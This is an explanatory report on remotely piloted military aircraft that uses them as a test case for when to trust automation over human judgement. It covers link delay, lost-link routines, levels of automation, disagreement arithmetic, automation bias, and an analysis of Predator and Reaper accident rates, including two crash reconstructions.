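# When to trust AI over human judgement in safety-critical control: remote piloting as a test case

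## Remote piloting, and what it means to trust a machine over a person

Safety-critical control is the work of running machines whose failure can kill people, such as aircraft and nuclear reactors. People now share much of that work with automation, meaning any system that independently does a task a person could do. Some automation follows rules that engineers wrote. Artificial intelligence (AI) is automation that learns its behaviour from data. When the automation's output conflicts with the judgement of the person in charge, designers and regulators usually have to decide long beforehand which one prevails.

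Remotely piloted aircraft are a good place to study when to trust a machine over a person, because an observer can look separately at moving the pilot out of the cockpit and handing decisions to a computer. The pilot flies or supervises the aircraft over a radio or satellite link. A computer often takes over part of the job as well, but the popular terms "drone" and "pilotless" can suggest that it has replaced the pilot.

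### How crews fly an aircraft they are not in

*Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, a survey of the field's human problems by Hobbs of NASA's Ames Research Center, covers everything from insect-sized craft to large jets. The best-known large ones are the American military's Predator, the bigger MQ-9 Reaper and the high-altitude Global Hawk. The pilot sits in a ground station that looks more like an office than a cockpit, with monitors, keyboards and pull-down menus. Hobbs blames poor station design for part of these aircraft's high accident rate. One pilot, hurrying to lower the landing gear, shut down the engine instead because the two switches were side by side.

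The pilot also loses most of the sensory cues that a cockpit provides, and can't hear hail on the fuselage, smell smoke or feel the aircraft level off. One pilot in Hobbs's interviews discovered a stuck throttle only when the display showed the aircraft 300 feet past its commanded altitude.

Commands reach the aircraft by direct radio link or by satellite. Near the ground station, an antenna transmits them directly, as long as terrain or the curve of the earth does not block the signal. This link reaches about 100 nautical miles, according to an Air Force operating concept for the Predator hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists. Farther out, commands go by satellite, which increases the delay.

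According to Hobbs, a command sent from a nearby antenna takes about 100 milliseconds to reach the aircraft, mostly because of processing at either end. The pilot must then wait for the result to come back to the screen. A hobbyist flying a model aircraft has only the outward delay, because the model is in plain view. By satellite, the round trip can take a second or more, and SatNews (2009), a trade news service, reported two seconds for Reaper drones.

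Signal delay can make a drone hard to land remotely. In an F/A-18 fighter, the pilot perceives the effect of moving the controls in less than a tenth of a second, according to Milliman's undated US Navy account, *UAVs test crash in simulator during latency testing*. Navy engineers added delay to simulated drone landings to find the point at which operators lost control. One operator explained that when the aircraft does not respond, the operator pushes further, then both inputs take effect at once and the operator overcorrects the other way. The operators crashed the simulated aircraft hundreds of times. Satellites in low orbit should ease the problem. The Reaper's maker reported that using them in early flight tests cut the delay significantly (SatNews, 2023).

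An aircraft that needed constant hand corrections would be nearly impossible to fly over a satellite link, and it would crash whenever the link dropped. Nearly all remotely piloted aircraft therefore have some automation that keeps them stable. The pilot's job becomes supervisory control, which means setting goals, such as a heading or a holding pattern, and monitoring while a computer operates the controls.

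For years the US Air Force had pilots take off and land remotely piloted aircraft by hand, and it split each flight between two crews to do so. Clausen describes one such sortie in *Flying the RPA mission*. A launch and recovery crew near the runway takes off using a direct radio link, switches on the aircraft's satellite terminal and hands control to a mission crew in the United States. The mission crew flies the task, then brings the aircraft back for the local crew to land. Each handover carries its own risk. In one case from Hobbs's interviews, the receiving station's controls were set with the parking brake off and the power at 80%, and the aircraft jumped its chocks.

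That division is now disappearing. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite* reported in 2023 that the Reaper's autopilot could handle both takeoff and landing, with a distant crew still responsible for safety of flight. Deployments that once took about 55 maintainers and a ground station went ahead with ten people. The U.S. Air Force fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper* (2026) describes the primary way of operating as a single US-based crew commanding the entire mission. The local pilots could leave because a computer now handled the takeoffs and landings, which a distant person could not do by hand.

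### When the link fails

No radio link works all the time, so the aircraft carries a stored routine for a lost link. Hobbs divides the event into three stages. At first the aircraft continues with its last command while an onboard timer runs, because many interruptions last only milliseconds. Once the timer passes a set limit, the aircraft begins the stored routine, which may be a climb to regain the signal or a flight to a chosen point. When the link returns, the pilot resumes control and must make sure that any control inputs made during the gap do not suddenly take effect. The Federal Aviation Administration's *UAS Lost Link*, a 2016 notice to American air traffic controllers, lists the routine's minimum contents: a route, orbit points, altitudes, communications procedures and preplanned places to end the flight if recovery is not feasible.

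The routine is a human decision made earlier, and it becomes outdated. Crews may have to update it as often as every ten minutes. Hobbs reports a flight on which nobody had updated it, and for a time a lost link would have sent the aircraft into terrain on the way to its next waypoint. The next crew caught the error at the handover. Another pilot, tired of the aircraft turning for home at each brief interruption, set the routine's timer to just under the length of the mission. *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, a later NASA study of these routines around busy airports, requires that the aircraft land safely even if the weather changes after contact ends.

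A half-working link to a remotely piloted aircraft can be worse than none, because a safe automatic landing may depend on the pilot cutting the link. Marchbank's *The unseen hand* recounts the loss of a Global Hawk in North Dakota in August 2021. Fourteen hours into the flight, the ground workstation locked up. The aircraft was programmed to return to base after this kind of failure, but the pilot did not cut the link, and the aircraft arrived too high, missed the runway and crashed. Air Force investigators found that if the pilot had cut the link, the aircraft would have descended normally and landed.

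### Three questions inside "pilotless"

"Pilotless" runs together where the person is, who operates the controls, and who has the last word. The answers vary independently.

| Situation | Where the person is | Who operates the controls | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model aircraft flown by hand | On the ground, in sight of it | Person | Person |
| Airliner on autopilot | Aboard | Computer | Person |
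| Reaper on a satellite link | In a distant ground station | Computer, on the pilot's commands | Person |
| The same Reaper after the link fails | In the station, cut off | Computer | Stored routine |

An airliner in cruise and a Reaper on patrol differ in the first column and agree in the other two. A Reaper's entry in the last column can change within seconds, without anyone leaving their seat. So evidence about remote aircraft does not automatically count for or against automation. A crash caused by signal delay is evidence about the pilot's location, and giving a computer more of the flying may prevent such crashes.

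The law has so far given final authority to a person. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, requires a remote pilot licence, a certificate of airworthiness and an operator certificate for international flights by remotely piloted aircraft. The operating rules apply from 26 November 2026, according to ICAO's *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*. One country's version of those rules, the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Operation of Aircraft* (2025), sets out duties for a "remote pilot-in-command", the counterpart of an airliner's captain.

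### From advice to action

Authority over the final decision can also pass to a machine gradually. *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?* (Cummings, 2014) reproduces a ten-step scale that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. At step one the computer offers no help. At step two it lists the options, at step three it narrows them to a few, and at step four it suggests one. At step five it carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At step six it gives the person a limited time to veto and then acts. From step seven it acts without asking, and the remaining steps differ only in what it tells the person afterwards, with step ten telling them nothing.

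The largest jump is between levels five and six, because the system no longer needs the pilot's consent and instead acts unless the pilot vetoes it. If the pilot is distracted or the radio link is dead, the action now goes ahead when before it would have stopped. The pilot has no real veto if the time allowed is shorter than a person needs to notice the message, understand it and get a reply through a satellite.

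Engineers often describe the steps more loosely, as a human in, on or out of the loop. In the loop, the person makes the decisions at every stage; on the loop, the machine initiates action and the person can take over; out of the loop, the person is informed after the flight. No single label fits a whole aircraft. A Reaper's autopilot holds the wings level without human input, but the aircraft changes its route only on command. Mary Cummings, an engineer and specialist in human control of automated systems, complained at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Man vs. Machine or Man + Machine?* (2018) that students told about a "level five" set out to design to it, even though any one mission mixes several levels.

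### Who is right when the two disagree

A rule about whether the person or the machine has the last word matters only when they disagree. The useful measure for choosing between them is therefore how often each is right in those cases, rather than their average accuracy across all cases.

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether another aircraft is on a collision course. Let $p_m$ be the machine's chance of answering correctly and $p_h$ the person's. With only two answers available, a disagreement means that exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the machine alone is right with probability $p_m(1-p_h)$ and the person alone with probability $p_h(1-p_m)$. The machine is therefore right in this share of disagreements:

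$$\frac{p_m(1-p_h)}{p_m(1-p_h)+p_h(1-p_m)}$$

If the machine is right 95% of the time and the person 90%, and their errors are independent, then in 1,000 decisions both would be right about 855 times and both wrong about 5 times. They would disagree in the other 140, and the machine would be right in 95 of those, or about 68%.

Although the person is less accurate than the machine overall, the person is right in nearly a third of the cases where they disagree. Always following the machine scores 950 out of 1,000, the same as the machine alone. Keeping a person involved improves that score only if something distinguishes the 45 cases in which the person is right from the 95 in which the machine is.

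Often the conditions indicate whether the machine or the person is more likely to be right. Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time overall, with 98% accuracy in ordinary conditions, which hold nine times out of ten, and 68% in unusual ones. The person is right 90% of the time in both. When the two disagree, the machine is right about 84% of the time in ordinary conditions but only about 19% in unusual ones. Following the machine in ordinary conditions and the person in unusual ones gets 97.2% of all decisions right, better than either alone. The machine's 95% is a correct average over both conditions, but the pilot makes each decision in one or the other.

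The formula's weakest assumption is that the person and the machine make errors independently. Suppose they share 30 errors per 1,000 cases instead of 5, with the same overall accuracy. Disagreements fall from 140 to 90, and the share in which the machine is right rises to 78%, so the person's objections become rarer and less often correct. Agreement also becomes less reliable. With independent errors, about one agreed answer in 170 is wrong. With the shared errors, it is about one in 30, and no disagreement draws attention to the mistake. Remote piloting makes shared errors more likely because the pilot sees little except what the aircraft's own sensors send down, so a sensor that misleads the computer will probably mislead the pilot too.

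A tool's advice can lead pilots to repeat its mistakes, so that their errors correlate with the tool's. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, put 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator with four versions of a tool for choosing an alternative airport, eight pilots to each. In one scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg and the tool recommended Hanover without accounting for the other Hamburg-bound flights that would also divert there. The pilots knew that the tool ignored anything missing from its table. Six of the eight who received only recommendations chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight who had no AI support. Among the eight who received recommendations but had also seen the tool's running hints about nearby airports before the emergency, three did so. Groups of eight give only a rough idea of the size of the effect, but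 ignorance is an unlikely explanation, because four other pilots had raised the traffic at Hanover unprompted in a preliminary discussion. A pilot who has already seen the recommendation can't give an independent second opinion. Some of the pilots proposed showing it only after the crew has decided.

The right choice also depends on how much harm each mistake does. A needless climb uses fuel and causes some discomfort, while failing to avoid a collision kills people. If the second mistake is a hundred times worse, acting is worthwhile whenever the chance of real danger exceeds about 1%. Suppose danger is present in one case in a hundred, with the same accuracies as before and independent errors. When the machine warns and the person sees no danger, the machine is right only about 2% of the time. (The 68% was an average over disagreements in both directions.) Obeying the warning is still correct,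 because 2% is above the threshold. Pilots who regularly get false alarms will find it hard to believe that they should obey a machine that is nearly always wrong in this kind of disagreement.

The time available also changes the calculation. A crew with ten minutes to decide can check another instrument or ask a controller instead of picking a side. Ten seconds is too short for that, and a late answer counts as a wrong one. If only half of the person's answers arrive in time, an accuracy of 90% becomes 45%, and the machine is right in about 96% of the disagreements. Traffic displays for remote pilots follow this logic. While another aircraft is more than about 35 seconds away, the display can suggest manoeuvres and leave the choice to the pilot. Hobbs expects that the aircraft will have to make a last-moment escape from a collision on its own, since the link may be down and the pilot may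 be too slow.

### Trust, and the person kept in reserve

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its record in that kind of situation warrants. People can trust a machine too much or too little. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong, as the pilots bound for Hanover did. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's advice, especially after seeing it err, even though it does better than the person. In the worked example, complete automation bias loses the 45 decisions that the person had right, while complete aversion loses the 95 that the machine had right, so aversion is worse there. In the unusual conditions, where the machine's accuracy drops to 68%, automation bias is much worse.

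A common compromise is to automate the routine work and keep a person to catch the failures. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the problems with this in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. The designer automates the easy tasks and leaves the hard ones to the operator. The operator's skill then fades from lack of practice, yet the abnormal situations that require intervention demand more skill than usual. The operator also has to monitor a system that hardly ever fails, which people do badly. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which seldom needs a person to intervene, may require the most spending on training.

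Later evidence is consistent with this. Cummings puts the limit of focused attention at 20 to 30 minutes, and Hobbs cites a study that found high levels of boredom and chronic fatigue among Predator pilots, partly because the ground station was quiet and comfortable. This is a problem for the disagreement formula because the person's accuracy depends on how much the machine leaves for them to do, so a designer can't look it up as a fixed number. Their accuracy is probably lowest in the rare emergency that was the reason for keeping a person at all.

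### What a machine can take over

Cummings offers a scale of four kinds of behaviour for judging in advance where a machine is likely to outperform a person. Three come from the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, and Cummings added the fourth.

Skills are trained, nearly automatic responses to a visible error, such as holding altitude and airspeed. Computers do these better than people if the sensors are reliable, because they don't tire or have the half-second lag of human nerves and muscles. Rules are procedures, such as the checklist for an engine warning. A computer will follow a checklist more consistently than any pilot, but it first has to pick the right one, and several faults can trigger the same alarm. Knowledge is needed when no checklist fits. The captain who lost both engines over New York in 2009 had to judge whether the aircraft could reach an airport, and chose to land in the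 Hudson River. The Airbus's computers still did part of the flying, holding the best gliding speed while he decided where to glide. Expertise is knowledge tested under widely different conditions, and Cummings reserves the word for people who have coped with many failures, not those who have only flown many hours.

Uncertainty rises along the scale, and Cummings argues that the case for a person grows with it. Skills are the best candidates for automation, rules are possible ones, and the computer should assist a person on the upper two steps. In 2014 Cummings judged knowledge-based reasoning to be beyond computers for the time being, and cited an algorithm that recognised cats in unlabelled images with 15.8% accuracy as a sign of slow progress. Learned systems now do a great deal of knowledge-based work, so the scale no longer shows which tasks are beyond machines. It is still a good guide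 to what to check: whether the sensors capture what matters, and how far conditions can differ from those in which the system has proved reliable. At the 2018 workshop Cummings showed how a few pieces of tape on a stop sign could make a vision system read it as a speed limit. A system that is excellent on average can still fail like this in a situation that a person finds easy.

Most of the automation with a long record in safety-critical work is not AI. Ordinary autopilots, automatic landing systems, collision warnings and reactor shutdown circuits follow rules that engineers wrote and can inspect. The airport tool in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues was also a hand-tuned scoring formula, though it had so many criteria that pilots could hardly tell why it preferred one airport to another. These systems still bear on whether to trust AI, because the arithmetic of disagreement between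 pilot and machine is the same however the machine reaches its answer, and so are the pilot's boredom, rusty skills and shortage of time. Confidence in the machine's accuracy carries over less well. Engineers can trace a written rule to the conditions it was meant for and test it at the limits of those conditions. Those limits are much harder to identify for behaviour learned from data, so a good record for written rules is weak evidence that a learned system will do as well.

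## Accident rates of Predator and Reaper drones against crewed aircraft

The US Air Force has flown Predators and Reapers for millions of hours and publishes their accident rates, usually measured in Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours. Class A mishaps, the military's most serious category of accident, involve a death, a permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft, or damage above a set cost. In the Air Force Safety Center's tables to 2021, the lifetime rate is 6.45 for the Predator and 2.32 for the Reaper.

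Crews flew both the Predator and the Reaper from the ground, so the pilot's location can't explain why the Predator's accident rate is nearly three times the Reaper's. The Predator was an early design with a piston engine, while the Reaper came later and has a turboprop. The Air Force acquired the Predator as a technology demonstration and rushed it into service, which affected the ground station, the manuals and the first training courses.

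Crewed aircraft have had lower accident rates than either the Predator or the Reaper. Air Force Times (2022) reported a crewed rate of 0.94 for fiscal year 2021, when the Reaper's was 1.76. For 2023, Air Force Times (2024) reported 1.18 for crewed aircraft and 2.91 for uncrewed ones, about two and a half times as high.

The newest drone figures give mishap counts but not flight hours. *A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) lists three uncrewed Class A mishaps in 2018, six in each of the next three years, four in 2022, nine in 2023, seven in 2024 and three in 2025 up to August. The overall increase it describes is measured from 2018, the full year with the fewest mishaps. The seven full-year counts average about six and vary slightly less than expected from chance alone. Over the whole decade the trend is downward, because about half of the 87 mishaps came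 before 2018, while the Predator was still in service.

In 2025, the Air Force had its fewest Class A aircraft mishaps in a decade, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*. Preliminary data showed 11 more by late May 2026, the lowest rate of the decade so far. These figures combine drones and crewed aircraft.

### How much a few accidents can move a rate

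The Reaper's rate for 2021 rests on five accidents in 283,810 hours:

$$\frac{5}{283{,}810}\times 100{,}000 \approx 1.76$$

One accident more or fewer would have changed the Reaper rate to 2.11 or 1.41. If accidents happen independently at a constant underlying rate, the 95% confidence interval for a count of five is 1.6 to 11.7 accidents in that many hours, or roughly 0.6 to 4.1 per 100,000 hours. The crewed rate of 0.94 lies inside that range. A Reaper fleet exactly as safe as the crewed aircraft would still have five or more accidents in about one year out of eight.

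Pooling the years 2020 to 2023 gives a firmer answer. The drones had 25 Class A mishaps in that period. If they flew about 300,000 hours a year, as the figures for 2021 and 2023 imply, their rate was about 2.1 per 100,000 hours, with an interval of 1.3 to 3.1. The crewed rate was 1.34 in 2020 and no higher than 1.18 in the next three years. The drones therefore probably had more serious accidents per hour than crewed aircraft, perhaps twice as many.

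The rise in 2023 and 2024 is weak evidence about remote piloting in particular, because crewed aircraft had more accidents too. Toropin and Kessler (2025) reported in *Data shows a spike in military aircraft accidents in 2024* that the Class A accident rate across all the services rose 55% between 2020 and 2024.

### Comparing aircraft at the same age

Part of the gap in accident rates between drones and crewed aircraft may come from the drones being newer types. A new type has undiscovered faults and crews who are still learning to fly it, so its accident rate usually falls as it accumulates flight hours. Comparing a new type with a mature one can make these early problems look like a lasting difference in safety.

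*Manned Versus Unmanned Aircraft Accidents, Including Causation and Rates* (Jaussi and Hoffmann, 2018) cites earlier research reporting that the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flight hours in the five years to 2005, compared with 3.0 for the U-2 spy plane and 1.6 for the A-10 attack jet. Over that period, the Predator fleet's cumulative flight hours rose from 17,476 to 140,735. The A-10 fleet had already flown almost 3.8 million hours when the period began.

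Air Force officers had already complained about such comparisons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, one of them, Montgomery, told reporters that it was unfair to call the Predator accident-prone because a small fleet was flying about ten times as much as a typical F-16 wing. The extra flying explains a high number of crashes but not a high accident rate, which already accounts for hours flown. Montgomery made a better argument that the Predator's accident rate was falling faster than the F-16's had at the same stage.

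Jaussi and Hoffmann tested that idea on the Reaper. They compared each aircraft's cumulative rate, which is its total Class A mishaps to date divided by its total hours to date. They made the comparison at seven points from 100,000 to 1,139,063 hours, each 50% higher than the last. When a point fell between two of the Air Force's annual figures, they estimated the rate by linear interpolation.

The comparison covers six crewed types: the F-16, F-15 and F-22 fighters, the A-10, the U-2 and the B-1 bomber. It excludes trainers, cargo aircraft and helicopters, and is limited to types with at least 250,000 flight hours that the Air Force was among the first to fly. The A-7 attack jet did not qualify because the Navy had already flown it for years, and its Air Force record lacks the usual early fall in accidents.

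These are the cumulative rates at four of the seven points. The U-2, B-1 and F-22 had not yet flown enough hours to reach the later ones.

| Total hours flown | Reaper | F-16 | F-15 | A-10 | U-2 | B-1 | F-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 15.2 | 10.6 | 12.6 | 13.3 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| 225,000 | 6.4 | 14.9 | 8.8 | 9.3 | 7.7 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 506,250 | 4.1 | 10.0 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 6.1 | 4.3 | – |
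| 1,139,063 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 3.9 | 3.9 | – | – | – |

At equal cumulative flight hours, the Reaper had a much lower accident rate than the F-16 and a somewhat lower rate than the U-2. Its rate started slightly higher than the F-15's and ended slightly lower, and it was lower than the A-10's throughout. The B-1 had a far lower rate at first, but the Reaper had caught up by 506,250 hours. The F-22 had a lower rate than the Reaper at every hour total it had reached, but the gap was shrinking.

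To decide which differences were significant, Jaussi and Hoffmann used a chi-square test. It takes the gap between two figures at each point, squares it, divides by the lower aircraft's figure and adds up the results:

$$\chi^2=\sum_i\frac{(O_i-E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

Here $E_i$ is the rate of the aircraft with the lower total and $O_i$ is the rate of the other. A difference counts as significant if the sum exceeds a critical value. Only the F-16's sum did, at 43.79 against a critical value of 12.59. The B-1's sum was slightly below its critical value, at 9.42 against 9.49.

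The test is unsuitable here because it is meant for counts of events, and Jaussi and Hoffmann applied it to rates. The result therefore depends on the unit, since multiplying every rate by some number multiplies the sum by the same number. Had they expressed the rates per 101,000 hours instead of per 100,000, the B-1's result would have been significant. When they repeated the test per 150,000 hours, they also dropped the 100,000-hour point, which had supplied about three quarters of the B-1's sum, and the sum fell to 3.30.

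The data points also overlap. The rate at 150,000 hours includes every accident from the first 100,000, so early accidents are counted again at each later point. Jaussi and Hoffmann's second test, the Mann-Whitney, has the same problem. They acknowledge that their use of chi-square is unusual and say they meant it to describe the data, not to support statistical conclusions.

A simpler check is to convert the last shared rate back into a number of accidents. At 1,139,063 hours, the Reaper had about 40 Class A mishaps, the F-15 and A-10 about 44 each, and the F-16 about 77. The difference from the F-16 is too large to be luck, but the differences from the F-15 and A-10 could be, so the paper's main findings hold despite its method. But the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two aircraft are equally safe. The comparison with the F-22 is based on about 14 accidents for one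 aircraft and 13 for the other, which would fit a true Reaper rate anywhere from half the F-22's to more than double. These numbers are consistent with Jaussi and Hoffmann's conclusion that the Reaper can be operated about as safely as an F-22, but they don't establish it.

The comparison also mixes aircraft from different periods. The F-16, F-15 and A-10 passed a million hours in the mid-1980s, and flying became safer after that. Jaussi and Hoffmann reply that the U-2 reached 506,250 hours only in 2009 and the B-1 only in 2007. But a cumulative rate still includes every crash from an aircraft's early decades, and the U-2 first flew in the 1950s. The F-22 is the only real contemporary of the Reaper in the group, and it had the better safety record.

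The Reaper also had a head start that the matching was supposed to rule out, because its maker had already built the Predator. The Strategist's *Mayday* notes that the Reaper could skip some basic problems of drone development. If the A-7 was excluded because of the Navy's experience, the Predator experience is at least a reason to give the Reaper's early figures less weight. But The Strategist found that the Reaper's loss rate looked similar to the Predator's at the same stage, so the head start may have been small.

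### The claim about private flying

In 2014 the Air Force compared its drones with general aviation, which covers most civil flying outside the airlines. Staff Sergeant Stanley (2014) reported 3.23 "losses" per 100,000 hours for the Predator, Reaper and Global Hawk, against more than 12 accidents in general aviation. Marshall, a former U-2 pilot who worked on Air Force aircraft safety, said drones flying over the house would be preferable to general aviation aircraft.

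The Air Force's drone figure appears to be a Class A mishap rate, whereas the civil definition of an accident covers any death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. A private pilot who bends a wing in a heavy landing has had an accident, even if the repair costs $60,000. Damage to a Reaper costing the same amount would have been a Class C mishap, two classes below Class A.

A rough correction removes most of the drones' advantage. Air Force Times (2018) counted 30 drone mishaps in 2013 and 49 in 2015, including the less serious classes. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft, Safer Every Day*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, gives 13 Class A mishaps for 2011 at a rate of 3.8 per 100,000 hours, which implies about 340,000 flight hours. If the drones flew about as much in 2013 and 2015, they had between 9 and 14 mishaps per 100,000 hours, close to the figure for general aviation. The estimate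 is crude, because it relies on flight hours from 2011 and the military count may include some accidents on the ground. It is still closer to a like-for-like comparison than 3.23 against 12.

Marshall's preference also depends on how heavy the aircraft is and where it crashes. A fully loaded Reaper weighs 10,500 pounds, far more than a typical private aeroplane. The drones did much of their flying over war zones and military ranges, and their record there is not enough to estimate how often one would hit a house.

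### What the rates leave out

The Air Force excludes losses to enemy action from its mishap figures. This is reasonable for judging pilots and machines, but the mishap rate can fall even when losses are heavy. By late May 2026, the service had its lowest mishap rate of the decade but had lost 14 aircraft that year, partly because of the war in Iran. Task & Purpose found 12 Reapers lost to non-combat accidents in Air Force reports going back to 2021, and quoted a warning that there was no plan to replace all the Reapers that enemies had shot down.

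The damage threshold for a Class A accident rose from $2 million in 2018 to $2.5 million by 2023, so an accident costing $2.2 million would have dropped a class without being any less dangerous. Accidents involving expensive aircraft also reach a fixed threshold more easily. In 2023, an F-35's engine sucked in a flashlight, causing about $4 million in damage. The same mistake on a cheaper aircraft might not have reached Class A.

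Including Class B mishaps changes the comparison. In 2023, these were mishaps that caused $600,000 to $2.5 million in damage or certain serious injuries. By Air Force Times' count, the Class B rate that year was 1.95 for crewed aircraft and 0.23 for drones. Adding Class A and Class B gives 3.13 for crewed aircraft and 3.14 for drones, so the two had serious accidents about equally often, but the drones' accidents nearly always fell in the worst class. A pilot aboard may sometimes save a damaged aircraft that a remote pilot would lose. The drones also have a single engine, and the Air Force can more easily accept losing a drone. The rates can't show how much each of these factors contributes.

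Accident rates per hour favour aircraft that make long flights, because takeoff and landing take up less of their time. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Accident Investigation* report describes a Reaper that hit the ground in August 2025 after a 19-hour mission. At two accidents per 100,000 hours, an aircraft flying 19-hour missions has an accident about once in 2,600 flights, while one flying two-hour missions has one in 25,000. Fighters also fly hard manoeuvres and close formations, which Reapers do not. One critic cited by Jaussi and Hoffmann proposed the MC-12, a small crewed reconnaissance aircraft, as a fairer match for the early Predator. Jaussi and Hoffmann left it out because civilians had flown the design for decades before the Air Force bought it.

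The accident rate's largest omission is that a drone crash can't kill its crew. Six of the ten aircraft that the Air Force lost to accidents in 2023 were uncrewed Reapers. A Reaper's spinning propeller did strike and kill a test engineer, Stephanie Rodriguez-Cosme, during ground testing that year, but her death isn't counted in the rate, which the Safety Center calculates from accidents in flight.

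Military drones can crash more often than crewed aircraft and still cause fewer deaths because no one is aboard. That advantage would disappear if they carried passengers. Two Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours would be intolerable for an airline, and proving that a rate is low enough for airline use takes far more evidence than these fleets can supply.

### A thunderstorm and a stall

Two accidents that Jaussi and Hoffmann reconstruct from Air Force investigations show how distance can affect a pilot's judgement.

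On 29 March 2013 a crew in Fargo, North Dakota, was flying an armed Predator by satellite over Afghanistan, north-east of Kandahar. About three hours into the flight, a weather technician warned of an approaching front and advised leaving by 10:00. At 9:45 a base expecting an imminent attack asked for the aircraft's support, and the crew and the technician agreed to stay until 10:30 at the latest. Lightning struck the ground within 10 nautical miles of the aircraft at 9:56, but the crew did not begin to leave until 10:28. Clouds surrounded the Predator, which flew into them at 10:35 and lost its satellite link four minutes later. The aircraft stalled or spun and crashed. Investigators concluded that lightning had damaged its electronics.

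Jaussi and Hoffmann suggest that the crew may have stayed partly because the weather put them in no physical danger. This is plausible, though a single case can't show it, and a pilot aboard might also have stayed to protect soldiers on the ground. Staying may even have been the right decision, since the crew in Fargo were risking only the aircraft for the soldiers' safety, while a pilot aboard would also have been risking their own life. The same willingness to take risks would be a serious fault in someone remotely flying passengers.

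The other accident happened on a training flight over Nevada on 7 June 2016. A launch crew handed a Reaper to a mission crew at 8,500 feet. The mission crew didn't notice that the autopilot's minimum altitude was set to 9,000 feet. They activated that setting while working through the handover checklist, and the aircraft began to climb.

The pilot saw the climb and took it for a malfunction. To get manual control quickly, the pilot used the "landing configuration" command, which switches off the autopilot and the automatic stall protection. The pilot then reduced power to descend and went back to the checklist without lowering the nose enough. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and that angle kept increasing. The pilot missed the audible and visual warnings. When the sensor operator, the other crew member, said the aircraft was stalling, the pilot added power but did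 not follow the recovery procedure. The Reaper spiralled into the ground about two minutes after the handover.

The autopilot was correctly following a setting that the crew did not know about, so the pilot's override interrupted a harmless climb and left the pilot flying manually without stall protection. A display showing the reason for the climb, or a way to take control without turning off the protection, might have prevented the accident.

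The lack of bodily cues probably made the stall harder to recognise. Pilots learn to sense an aircraft slowing down from its movement, the sound of air over the airframe and the vibration of the engine. Applicants for an American private pilot certificate must show they know how to recognise a stall by sight, sound and feel. A remote pilot has only a narrow camera view and the station's alarms. However, the sensor operator also lacked bodily cues and still recognised the stall. The investigators blamed the pilot for putting the checklist ahead of flying the aircraft, a mistake that pilots on board also make.

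### How often people are to blame

Estimates of how many drone accidents involve human error range from 42% to 79%. Williams's 2004 study for the Federal Aviation Administration, *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data*, found human factors in 67% of Predator accidents from 1999 to 2003. Jaussi and Hoffmann collected three later results. A 2006 analysis found human error in 79.1% of older Air Force drone accidents, most of them involving Predators. A 2008 study found crew failures in 50.5% of 95 Predator accidents and near misses. A 2013 study found human error in 42% of 52 Class A mishaps involving Predators and Reapers.

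The studies differ partly because they count different things. "Human factors" can include poor supervision and badly designed controls, while "crew failures" covers only the people flying. The 2008 study included events that did no damage, while the 2013 study included only the worst crashes. Williams allowed an accident to have several causes, so the shares for people, aircraft and maintenance add up to 126%. Some of the decline may be real, since the latest study covers 2004 to 2012, when crews and training had matured.

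How an accident is classified also depends heavily on the investigators' judgement. In the 2013 Predator accident, the crew chose to stay near a storm after a warning and a nearby lightning strike, yet the official investigation found no human factors. Another board might have called the delay in leaving a decision error.

Pilots are responsible for a similar share of accidents in crewed flying. In American general aviation in 2014, they were responsible for 75% of non-commercial accidents and 63% of commercial ones. In both crewed aircraft and these drones, the most common errors are slips in basic flying skills, followed by bad decisions and then misperceptions. The high share in private flying does not prove that private pilots are worse, because less reliable aircraft have more mechanical accidents, which lowers their pilots' share. The Reaper lost over the Mediterranean in December 2024,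 for example, came down because its propeller separated from the engine, which no pilot or autopilot could have fixed.

These shares limit how many accidents better automation could have prevented. In the 2013 study, operator error was the main cause of about a quarter of all accidents, or 59% of those that involved human error. If the same share applied to the Reaper's whole career, a computer that prevented all of these accidents and caused none of its own would have lowered the Reaper's lifetime rate from 2.32 to about 1.7, which is still above the crewed rates of recent years. Most of the remaining improvement would have to come from engines, electrical systems and maintenance.

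Officials predicted a shift to uncrewed flight well before the drones had matched the safety record of crewed aircraft. A 2013 US Department of Transportation report projected that uncrewed operations would outnumber crewed commercial and military ones by 2035. In 2015 the Navy secretary, Ray Mabus, said that the F-35C would almost certainly be the last crewed strike fighter the Navy would buy. Jaussi and Hoffmann expect the safety record of uncrewed aircraft to catch up "someday", but give no date.

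## Automatic or hand-flown landing: US Army and Air Force drones

In the 2000s, US Air Force officers who had trained in crewed aircraft landed the Predator drone by hand. The US Army left landing to software on the Shadow, a surveillance drone about nine feet long, and planned to do the same on the Sky Warrior, its own version of the Predator, now called the Gray Eagle. The Army's operators were enlisted specialists who had never flown crewed aircraft, according to The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual*. The difference between the two services provides a rough, unplanned test of whether software lands a drone more safely than a trained pilot flying it remotely.

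### The 2009 dispute

John Young, the Pentagon's departing head of acquisition, took the Army's side in 2009. He complained that the Air Force had left automatic landing out of the Predator's budget despite losing a third of the Predators it had bought. According to Pentagon figures reported by the trade publication GCN, the Air Force had lost 65 of its 195 Predators in Class A mishaps since 1994. Human error accounted for 36% of those losses, and 15% of the accidents happened during landing.

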